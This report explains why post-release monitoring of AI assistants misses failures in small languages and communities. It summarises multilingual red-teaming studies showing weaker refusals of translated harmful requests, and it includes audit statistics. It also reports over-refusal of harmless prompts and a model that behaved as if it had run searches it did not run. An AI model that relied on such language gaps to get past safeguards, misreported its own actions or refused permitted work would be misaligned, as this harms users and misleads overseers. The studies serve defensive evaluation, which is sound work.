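# Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Less-Used Languages and Small User Communities

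## What deployment monitoring sees and what it leaves out

Deployment monitoring means checking how an AI system behaves with real users after its release. Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude do this mostly with software. They sample conversations, have other models score and summarise them, and study the resulting patterns. This method works better for the largest groups of users than for speakers of languages that make up a small share of the traffic, or for other groups too small to stand out in a sample.

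In an invented case, a language has 60,000 speakers, who count the hours from dawn, so "hour two" means eight in the morning. A woman pastes an English letter from a hospital into an assistant and asks for a translation into her language. The letter schedules her operation for 8 a.m., but the assistant writes "hour eight", which means two in the afternoon. The grammar is fine, so she suspects nothing, arrives six hours late and blames the hospital. The same assistant gets the hours right in Swahili, whose speakers also count from dawn, because it had far more Swahili text to learn from. Someone who writes to the assistant only in English will never see the error.

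### Why companies monitor after release

Developers test a model before they release it. They run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and they hire people to provoke bad behaviour, which is called red-teaming. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) points out that both methods find only the problems somebody thought to look for. A tester is unlikely, for example, to write a question about hours counted from dawn in a language with 60,000 speakers. The paper describes Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to study real conversations with its model Claude and now calls Anthropic Insights.

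Monitoring real traffic has revealed both misuse and faults in safety tools. Using Clio, Anthropic's staff found a network of accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, a pattern that broke the rules even though no single conversation did. They also found errors in the company's safety classifiers, the models that flag conversations as harmful or against the rules. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when a user asked for a translation of it, and they wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV. When Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, in October 2024, it ran Clio on a large sample of those conversations because staff accepted that they could not foresee every risk.

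Each of these discoveries depended on a large number of similar conversations. Tamkin and colleagues list this among Clio's basic limits. The tool picks up patterns across many conversations and is no use for rare ones, however serious. It also cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

### One conversation, stage by stage

The hospital letter first has to get into the sample. Tamkin and colleagues drew a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has used a smaller sample for its public usage statistics. In its notes to data running to December 2025, it described a sample of 100,000 consumer messages a month and warned that figures based on small parts of it are less stable. Suppose that speakers of the invented language account for one conversation in 100,000. A sample of a million then holds about ten of their conversations, across all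 subjects, and the letter is probably not among them. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a Clio run at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or under $500 for a million, so computing costs do not explain why samples stay this size. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, has since moved from seven-day samples to continuous daily sampling at a higher rate, according to a 2026 edition. This brings in more conversations from every group but does not change each group's share.

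If the letter does get in, software has to identify its language. Clio attaches "facets" to each conversation, meaning attributes such as its topic, language and number of turns. The woman typed one line in her own language above a page of English, and a detector could easily label the whole exchange as English. Labeling users instead of conversations loses even more information. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) assigns each user a single primary language, the one used in more of their messages than any other. Someone who writes mostly in English for work but uses a smaller language for family matters counts as an English user.

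The next step is scoring, and much of it checks for misuse rather than failures to help. In one Clio study, a model rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for signs of concerning behaviour. Averaged by topic, the ratings agreed fairly well with Anthropic's safety classifiers (a correlation of 0.71), which are also designed to detect misuse. The woman did not misuse the assistant, so her conversation would score a 1. Other scores measure whether the assistant did its job. For its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude assess whether each conversation succeeded. A language model used this way is an automated judge. If the judge lacks the same information about the hours that the assistant lacked, it would probably mark the letter a success, because the woman did not complain in the chat and the transcript contains no other clue.

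A model then summarises the conversation, leaving out private details. The question in Clio's main study of usage was "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" A good, accurate answer would be that the user wanted a medical letter translated. That answer leaves out the mistake because the question is about the request, not the quality of the reply.

Clio groups these summaries into clusters. Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and an algorithm called k-means divides the embeddings into a set number of clusters, each around a central point. The hospital letter is grouped with thousands of other translated letters, most of them in widely used languages. A model reads some conversations from each cluster and gives the cluster a title and a description, and Clio arranges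 thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings. In research runs, it also discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, to protect privacy. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping can be inaccurate for rare topics and that a broad label can hide an important subtopic.

What people can see of the results depends on the purpose of the run. In research runs they see categories and percentages but never the conversations, so errors in the categories "are hard to catch", according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The company let three outside research groups study roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 using their own questions. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on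 Claude's traffic, because WildChat leans towards casual and creative use. The same could happen if researchers refine a question on English conversations and then apply it to all languages.

For safety runs, Anthropic drops the size thresholds and can trace results to individual accounts, and a few authorised staff may open conversations that the system has flagged. This is the only stage at which a person might read the letter, but nothing has flagged it, and a reviewer would have to know the language to notice anything wrong.

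Public reports leave out still more. OpenAI's chart of the fastest-growing languages on ChatGPT covers only those that had at least a million active users in June 2026. The invented language has too few speakers to appear on it, even if all of them used ChatGPT daily. The world map in OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which the company updated in October 2026, omits countries with insufficient data.

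### Low-resource languages, low-volume languages and small communities

Discussions of this subject often run together three conditions that need different remedies.

A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data for training and testing, however many people speak it. Tamil has about 80 million speakers and is still low-resource. More data and better tests would help its speakers most.

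A low-volume language is one that makes up a tiny share of a particular system's traffic, however much data exist for it. Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers, but its government has paid for large collections of text and speech. An assistant may handle Icelandic well, but a random sample of its traffic will contain too little Icelandic to confirm that. The company can address this by changing how it draws the sample. Volume also depends on the system, since a language rarely used on ChatGPT may be the main language of a local health service's chatbot.

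A small community is a group of users small enough to be rare in a sample, such as the speakers of a dialect, the members of a congregation or patients with a rare disease. These users may write in ordinary English, and then a breakdown by language will not reveal that an assistant keeps giving bad advice about one rare disease, because those conversations are all labeled "English". Analysts need to know that the group exists before they can look for it.

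These conditions often occur separately, though they occur together for the woman with the letter. Burmese is low-resource, yet it was one of the three languages whose share of ChatGPT users had grown most since July 2023, along with Uzbek and Kazakh. OpenAI limited that comparison to larger languages, so Burmese must have at least a million active users. A million users would still be a small share of a service with a billion. If they sent as many messages as other users, they would supply about 100 of the messages in a random sample of 100,000.

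### How the traffic divides

By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. These are all large languages, so overall growth in non-English use is weak evidence about use of the hundreds of much smaller languages.

Anthropic's figures go by country, which is a crude stand-in for language because people in India, for example, write to Claude in English, Hindi, Tamil and many other languages. The figures still give an idea of how quickly usage falls down the ranking. The United States had 21.6% of Claude.ai use in Anthropic's September 2025 report, and India came second with 5.8% in a country brief that November. *How Australia Uses Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) puts Australia eleventh in February 2026, with 1.6%, and divides the Australian total by state and territory. In a sample of a million conversations,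 the number to expect from a state or territory is a million times Australia's share times that place's share of the Australian total.

| Place | Share of Claude.ai use | Conversations in a sample of one million |
|---|---|---|
| United States (September 2025 report) | 21.6% | 216,000 |
| India (November 2025) | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| Australia (February 2026) | 1.6% | 16,000 |
| Tasmania (0.6% of Australia's use) | about 0.01% | about 100 |
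| Northern Territory (0.1% of Australia's use) | about 0.002% | about 16 |

Most speakers of several Aboriginal languages live in the Northern Territory, including most of the few thousand who speak Warlpiri. The sample has only 16 conversations from the whole territory, most of them presumably in English, so there is almost no chance that any are in Warlpiri. Australia is also a favourable case, since Australians use Claude about four times as much as the country's working-age population would predict. Anthropic's charts comparing countries include only those with at least 200 sampled conversations, far more than the territory's 16.

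Speaker numbers alone overstate how visible a language is likely to be. In its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that use per person varies widely between countries and closely follows income. Anthropic reported in March that the gap had widened slightly by February, when the 20 countries with the heaviest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%. A language whose speakers mostly live in poor countries will usually generate less traffic than one with as many speakers in rich countries.

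### Traffic outside the developer's view

All these figures describe people who use an assistant through a personal account. In their usage research, Tamkin and colleagues left out business customers on the Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who reaches Claude through the API, which other companies use to build products on the model. Their safety runs included some API traffic, but not traffic from trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic does not keep conversations. The later Economic Index reports also sample API traffic, but only requests that go directly through Anthropic.

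OpenAI's Signals data similarly leave out enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding tool. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) also left out education products, so its figures understate use at work and in education, as OpenAI acknowledged. OpenAI's published statistics also exclude users under 18, so they omit a teenager who does homework in a minority language, even on a personal account.

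These exclusions protect customers' confidentiality, but they probably hurt small languages more than large ones. Someone who speaks a little-used language may never open ChatGPT or Claude, but may use the same model through a clinic's appointment line, a ministry's help page or a school's tutoring program. If the hospital in the invented case had built its own translation service on the API, the mistranslated hour would be in the hospital's records, and the hospital might have nobody assigned to read them.

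Developers have no record of how some models are used. Several companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model privately. Any logs of the conversations then belong to whoever runs the copy, so the developer has nothing to sample. Groups that build tools for small languages have good reason to choose such models, because they can train them further on their own texts.

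## How AI assistants fail in rarely checked languages

Developers see little of what their assistants do in small languages, so most evidence about failures there comes from controlled tests. Researchers write a set of prompts, translate it into several languages, send every version to the same model and compare the replies. The prompts are usually harmful requests, such as for help with a violent crime, which an assistant should refuse in any language. Few users make such requests, but researchers use them because refusals are easier to score across many languages than the quality of advice.

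### Refusals of harmful requests

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three small models from 2024 with downloadable weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten languages with more than 1% of the archive counted as high-resource, seven with between 0.1% and 1% as medium-resource, and six with less than 0.1% as low-resource. The low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, each with well over ten million speakers. The models received 572 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones in every language, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each reply was a refusal.

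On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. From high-resource to low-resource languages, the refusal rate fell from 85.6% to 28.8% for Qwen, from 83.5% to 32.5% for Llama and from 94.5% to 70.3% for Gemma. The models still rarely refused harmless prompts, doing so 9.8% of the time in low-resource languages. Human reviewers agreed with the automated judge on 92.5% of 600 replies. Most of the judge's errors were replies it misclassified as refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower. In many cases where the models failed to refuse, their internal activations still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, which suggests that the failure was often in producing a refusal rather than in recognizing harm.

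The gap also appears within Europe. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.65% of harmful prompts in German and 21.11% in Czech, which the paper classes as low-resource. All seven open models compared did worse in Czech than in German, but the margins varied widely. One gave unsafe answers to 0.75% of harmful prompts in German and 1.50% in Czech, so a large gap is avoidable, at least for a language with as much text as Czech.

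Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. This is weaker evidence than the 23-language study. Each language had only 14 prompts, so a single reply changes a rate by about seven percentage points. The English prompts were blunt, while the West African ones set the same aim in a local cultural context, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of language from that of wording. Faruna's software recognised refusals mainly by English phrases such as "I cannot" and could have counted a refusal in Yoruba as compliance. The paper also miscalculates Igala's score on its headline measure, the share of English refusals lost in another language. The paper's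 formula gives 0.61, but it reports 0.55, which is 90% minus 35%.

Welo Data (2025), which sells multilingual training data, said in a press release that its test of ten models and 79 languages also found weaker protections in low-resource languages.

### Replies that neither refuse nor help

A model that fails to refuse a harmful request may still give no harmful help, because its reply may be nonsense. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, asked native speakers to check for this. The team prepared 400 harmful requests in English, including 228 new ones about Nigerian settings. They translated the requests into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin and sent all three versions to six models. Two native speakers of each language then scored a sample of 120 replies from each model in that language, recording whether each reply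 was harmful and, separately, whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Yoruba | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 55% | 13% | 6% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 1% | 18% | 41% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 0% | 16% | 31% | 31% |
| Aya 101 | 5% | 0% | 60% | 25% | 28% |
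| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 0% | 34% | 11% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% | 1% | 13% | 1% | 8% |

Qwen3 32B gave the fewest harmful replies in Yoruba, but it understood only 8% of the prompts, so the low count doesn't show that it is safe. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes repeated the prompt word for word. Aya 101, whose training covered 101 languages including Yoruba, sometimes produced stock phrases unrelated to the request.

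GPT-4o mini's results are more worrying. It understood most of the Yoruba prompts but refused almost none, and its rate of harmful replies was more than double its English rate. Qwen3 32B showed a similar pattern in Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English. It understood 87% of the Pidgin prompts and gave harmful replies to 28%, compared with 13% in English. Harm may therefore be greatest where a model understands a language well enough to comply but does not yet refuse reliably in it. If so, a developer who improves a model's Yoruba could raise the rate of harmful replies before lowering it. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood both languages well and kept its harmful replies at or below the English rate, so a model can understand these languages well without giving more harmful replies in them.

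The scores for understanding may be misleading. Annotators judged that GPT-4o mini understood only 50% of the English prompts, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of them, and the annotators may have seen no sign of understanding in a bare refusal.

Separating these outcomes helps reconcile seemingly contradictory figures for Llama 3.1 8B. In the study by Aziz and colleagues, the model did not refuse about two-thirds of harmful requests in low-resource languages. Anyanwu and colleagues recorded no refusals in Yoruba, yet only 11% of the replies were harmful. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) counted 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts, or 9.3%, across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Many of the requests that the model did not refuse probably drew replies too garbled to do harm. The English results agree less well. *A Translational Note* found no unsafe answers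 to 75 English prompts, while the Nigerian study found harmful content in 34% of the same model's English replies. The Nigerian study's prompts included requests for ethnic stereotypes, which models seldom refused, so the rate of harmful answers depends heavily on the prompts used.

Leading models have improved since researchers first measured the problem. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies, among them a 2023 test in which harmful requests translated into low-resource languages succeeded with GPT-4 79% of the time, against less than 15% for high-resource languages. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, tested much newer models in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Twi, Wolof and isiZulu. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the replies from 0 to 100 on safety, cultural understanding and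 quality of language. Four of the ten models show the range:

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna scored only about 2 points lower for safety in the African languages than in English, but about 13 points lower for language quality. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 5 points lower for safety and 24 lower for language quality. For users of these two models, poor language is now a larger problem than missing refusals. Smaller open models, which local organisations can afford to run, still had both problems. GPT-5.6 Luna's lead may be somewhat inflated, because the judge model belongs to the same family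 and language models tend to give higher scores to models related to them. Azime and colleagues also warn of "incidental non-assistance", where weak models often failed to assist with harmful requests only because their replies were broken or incomplete. Evaluators who simply count harmful answers would record these failures as safe behaviour.

### Separating a hard prompt from a hard language

A raw success rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer, can rise for several reasons. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 15 of 300 prompts in English and to 30 of the same 300 in Swahili. Its safeguards may be slightly weaker throughout Swahili, which makes a harmful answer somewhat more likely on every prompt. Or they may work as well as in English except on 15 prompts, which the translator garbled or which concern things Swahili speakers describe differently. The rate is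 10% in both cases, but the model needs more training in Swahili in the first case, and someone needs to read the 15 prompts in the second. Comparing rates between studies is even harder, because one set of prompts may be more likely to draw harmful answers than another.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separate these causes with item response theory, a method from exam design. Examiners use it to estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, so that a student who took a hard paper does not look weaker than one who took an easy paper. In the safety version, the model is the student, a harmful prompt is the question and a safe reply is a correct answer. The probability of a safe reply is

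P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability, with zero giving 50%. In the first bracket, θ is the model's general tendency to reply safely, and δ adjusts that tendency for one language. In the second, β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the difficulty a language adds to every prompt, and τ is any extra difficulty specific to one prompt in one language. The multiplier α is larger for prompts that separate safer models from less safe ones more sharply. For English, δ, γ and τ are fixed at zero.

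In an invented example, θ is 2 and both β and α are 1. In English, the expression in square brackets then equals 1, and the chance of a safe reply is 73%. If Swahili adds a general difficulty of 0.5, the chance falls to 62% for every prompt of this kind. If one prompt also has a τ of 1.5 in Swahili, the chance for that prompt falls to 27%. A raw rate of safe replies would average that prompt with the rest.

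It is impossible to tell from the replies alone how much of a gap is due to γ and how much to τ, because adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from each of its τ values leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts that had behaved most alike across languages and held their τ values close to zero. They also assumed that most other prompts had little language-specific difficulty unless the data showed otherwise.

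The team used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages. They sent each prompt ten times in each language to 61 configurations, each combining one model with one setting for the randomness of its replies. This produced about 1.9 million replies from five commercial model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. GPT-5.2 scored the replies, and its scores matched those of two human evaluators on 93% to 97% of a sample of 300.

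Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. The team checked whether Grok seemed safer in other languages only because it misunderstood the prompts, but such replies made up just 2.2% of the total, and correcting for them hardly changed the result. On a second test set, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations also failed most often in English.

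The 61 configurations come from only 16 models, so the reversal reflects the behaviour of a few model families and is not 22 independent findings. It also does not contradict the results for small open models, because Javanese, Swahili and Bengali are among the largest low-resource languages and the study included nothing as small as Igala. But it does show that a company cannot treat its English failure rate as a best case or a worst case for its other languages, and has to measure the rate in those languages.

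An average for each language is not enough either. Zhang and colleagues tested how well different statistical models predicted held-back replies, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that used only the language scored 0.531, while the full model scored 0.940, or 0.888 without τ. Prompts with unusual extra difficulty were most common in Javanese (44% of the prompts outside the anchor set) and Swahili (34%), compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Many of these prompts concerned theft or weapons. A monitoring team could therefore see a good average for Javanese even if the assistant failed badly on a few subjects.

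The method did worse than a simple table of past results for each prompt and language (0.834 against 0.863) when the team used it to predict the behaviour of a model family they had left out completely. Its results also depend on the choice of English as the reference language. When the team refitted the model with other reference languages, any two lists of the 100 most affected prompts shared only about 55 prompts on average. The lists are useful for deciding which prompts to read first, but a prompt's place on one does not prove that the language caused the failure.

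### Failures in ordinary use

Safeguards also block some harmless requests. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) tested safe prompts in English and 11 other languages. Qwen2.5-7B refused too many of them in all 11 other languages, including French, Spanish and Chinese as well as Bengali and Persian. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refused too few harmful requests outside English. Both models were also worse at mathematics in the lower-resource languages, by up to 20 percentage points for Llama and 15 for Qwen. A student who asks in Bengali for help with mathematics homework may therefore get a fluent explanation of a wrong answer.

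Safety training can also make a reply less useful without causing a refusal. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four larger open models with copies altered to remove most of their tendency to refuse. Both versions answered harmless questions on sensitive-sounding subjects in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and GPT-5-mini picked the more helpful reply. A model's weakness in Thai affects both versions, so the comparison isolates the effect of safety training fairly well.

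The judge preferred the altered copy more often in most of the other languages than in English, which means that safety training had worsened answers more for those users. On two of the three question sets, refusals explained little of the difference. The ordinary models answered, but with fewer practical steps and narrower coverage. Qwen3-32B's safety training appeared to worsen answers very little for some non-English users, but Yoon and colleagues found that it was hardly taking effect in those languages. A monitoring system that counts refusals would miss the less complete answers, and so would most users, because they never see the fuller English reply.

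Wrong information about health can do more direct damage. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. These individual examples show that the failure happens, but not how often. A safety classifier may miss such a failure because the question is innocent and the danger lies in a false statement about a product that people outside the region may never have heard of.

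Larger tests have covered elections, but only in widely spoken languages. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested consumer models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on voting in the United States. For each state, the researchers used 15 ordinary questions about when, where and how to vote and five about past controversies or disputed claims. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which published the report, says the dataset has 2,400 prompts and replies, 400 for each model. The models performed worse in Spanish than in English. De la Fuente told the news outlet Factchequeado that this may be because they had fewer sources available in Spanish.

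A larger study, commissioned by a campaign group, covered 151,872 answers from seven products, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Google's AI search summaries. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, also report significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions.

These results are for Spanish, which has hundreds of millions of speakers and is one of the most common languages on ChatGPT. Missing sources, the explanation given for the results, should be a bigger problem in smaller languages. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, while some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers and comparatively few pages. Answers to legal questions probably suffer in the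 same way. A tenant who asks about eviction in a language with few legal texts online may get an answer that fits another country's law.

Garbled replies matter most when the user is in distress. If someone writes in Yoruba about wanting to die and the assistant repeats the message back, it has failed that person, but a test for harmful content would not detect the failure. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes similar failures with prompts that mixed languages. The model sometimes replied in the wrong language, treated the prompt as a text to translate or wrote something incoherent. The researchers had planned to sort replies into harmful and harmless, but many fitted neither label.

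Cultural misreadings are harder to count, and they do not always depend on the language of the conversation. In AfriGuard, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 77.3 for cultural understanding on prompts about African countries written in the African languages, and only 80.2 on the same prompts in English, so most of its difficulty came from the subject rather than the language. Someone who writes in English about a family dispute in Ghana may get the same poor advice as someone who writes in Twi. In the Nigerian tests, requests for stereotypes about ethnic, regional or religious groups drew harmful replies 44% of the time in Pidgin, more than any other kind of request. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tests for less obvious mistakes by placing cultural sensitivities inside everyday requests whose wording does not signal a risk.

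### Translated prompts and what people actually write

Most of these results depend on translated prompts, and many languages have no test at all. Evaluations for the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks, are "especially concentrated in English", according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

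Some test prompts are mistranslated. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check 945 MultiJail prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The speakers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, so about 11% were flawed, even though MultiJail's creators had used human translators. In one case, a request about hot-wiring a car had become a question about warming one up. The test may count a helpful answer to that question as a failure, although the answer is harmless. For *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, reviewers checked 720 prompts and replaced 28. Tamil had the highest share of replacements, at 5 of 60.

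Another problem is that a language model used as the translator may refuse to translate a harmful request. Al Sahili and colleagues had to repair 978 of 6,820 translations in two of their prompt sets, some because of missing text or faulty formatting, and recovered all but four. Dropping the failed translations instead could have removed some of the most harmful prompts from the test in the languages that the translator handled worst. A later check of the whole collection found that 1.2% of the items were still in English, although they had passed the automatic format checks.

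Mistranslation explains some of the strangest results but not the general pattern. Some prompts were harder in one language than expected from their English versions, and in the study by Zhang and colleagues, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in this extra difficulty. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme results and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to an American institution or a threat that no longer sounded threatening.

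Translated text also leaves out some of the ways people write. Speakers of Yoruba and Pidgin routinely mix in English, and the review by Lemofouet and colleagues cites evidence that mixed-language prompts weaken safeguards. Someone typing on a phone may leave out tone marks, spell by ear or switch to dialect. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) asks speakers to rate test prompts separately on how natural the wording is, how well the cultural details fit and whether the safety label is right. Its instructions warn them not to treat dialect or mixed language as an error.

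Test prompts can cover local subjects without having been written in the local language. For AfriGuard, the model Grok 3 wrote scenarios and prompts in English about particular African countries. Native speakers judged whether the scenarios were plausible and authentic, Google's software translated the prompts, and annotators corrected the translations. Anyanwu and colleagues used Google Translate for their Yoruba prompts and had a native linguist edit them, while a native speaker translated the Pidgin prompts by hand. Faruna wrote the West African prompts directly in each language, but no other native speakers reviewed them. The subjects in all three projects are closer to local life than those in a translated American test set, but none of the projects used messages that people had sent to an assistant for their own purposes.

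It is unclear which way machine translation biases the results. *A Translational Note* treats its rate of unsafe answers as a lower bound because its prompts were machine-translated, and safeguards should do worse with text that reads as local. That is plausible for a model that understands the language well. But the Yoruba results suggest that a model with a weak grasp of a language may produce fewer harmful answers and more useless ones as the text gets harder to follow. Translated tests could then overstate the danger from harmful requests and understate how often ordinary users get no help. They also omit questions that depend on local knowledge, such as how speakers of a language count the hours.

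## How many conversations an audit needs to find a failure

In a behavioural audit, reviewers examine a sample of conversations or test prompts to estimate how often a system misbehaves. Auditing real conversations avoids the weaknesses of translated prompts because it uses what people wrote. But a random sample contains few conversations in any low-volume language.

Suppose a company draws 1,000,000 conversations at random, and one language makes up 0.02% of its traffic. The sample should contain about 200 conversations in that language, give or take 30. This hypothetical language has twenty times as much traffic as the one in the hospital case, which would supply about ten conversations. The calculations below optimistically assume that software identifies every conversation's language correctly and that reviewers recognise every failure they read.

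### The chance of finding at least one failure

Let q be the failure rate in the language, meaning the share of conversations in which the assistant does the wrong thing. Each conversation then goes well with probability 1 − q. If the conversations are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more likely, all n of them go well with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure is the remainder:

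P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If 0.5% of conversations contain a failure, a sample of 200 will contain one on average, but reviewers would find none about 37% of the time (0.995^200).

A failure rate of 0.5% can be consistent with the results of controlled tests in which some models failed to refuse more than half of harmful requests. Those tests consist entirely of harmful requests, which are rare in real traffic. If 1% of conversations in the language contain a harmful request and the assistant complies with half of them, it fails in 0.5% of conversations in the language. The audit would contain about two harmful requests in the language.

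The failures still add up across a whole service. If the company handles a billion conversations a month, 200,000 of them are in this language, and about 1,000 of those fail. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that people use these models so heavily that behaviour never observed during development can become prominent after release.

The table shows how quickly the chance of detecting a failure falls as failures become rarer. The last two columns give the sample sizes needed for a 95% chance of detection.

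| Failure rate in the language | Expected failures in 200 conversations | Chance of finding at least one | Conversations in the language for a 95% chance | Total random sample to obtain them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | over 99.9% | 59 | 295,000 |
| 1% | 2 | 87% | 299 | 1.5 million |
| 0.5% | 1 | 63% | 598 | 3 million |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% | 2,995 | 15 million |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 2% | 29,956 | 150 million |

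The totals are large because a random sample yields only two conversations in the language for every 10,000 drawn. Stratified sampling, which draws from each group separately, requires far fewer conversations.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same formula to safety benchmarks and argues against dismissing modest samples. With about 300 independent prompts, the chance of missing a failure that occurs 1% of the time is below 5%. By the same reasoning, 200 conversations are plenty to find a mistake that affects one conversation in twenty.

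Some real failures are much rarer than that. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They found that GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a sample of 200 conversations would have only about a 7% chance of containing at least one example.

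### What a clean result rules out

If reviewers find no failures in the 200 conversations, the true rate may still be above zero. The useful question is how high it could be. By convention, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a guide to small medical trials, derives this limit by setting (1 − q)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for q:

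q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an audit of 200 conversations finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.49%, at 95% confidence. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of conversations, gives almost the same result, 1.5%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. In the invented service, a 1.5% failure rate would mean 3,000 failed conversations a month.

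Drug-safety teams use the rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. They can also apply it to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. The paper warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Likewise, 1.5% is an upper limit on the language's failure rate, not an estimate of it. A language with 50 clean conversations gets a limit of about 6%, while one with 500,000 gets 0.0006%. The higher limit reflects less evidence and does not mean that the assistant serves the smaller language worse.

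Williams and colleagues set a much stricter standard for their audit. They predicted in advance that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in about 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic, the lowest rate they considered detectable. By the rule of three, establishing a limit that low takes 100,000 conversations without a failure. To get that many in the invented language, the company would have to randomly sample 500 million conversations.

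Kaur instead measures how far a clean result should shift someone's belief from a higher failure rate towards a lower one. A sample of 200 conversations has a 13% chance of containing no failures if the rate is 1%, and a 37% chance if it is 0.5%. A clean result should therefore cut the odds in favour of the higher rate to just over a third of what they were. The same result is less informative when failures are rarer. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances are 82% and 90%, and the odds fall by only about a tenth.

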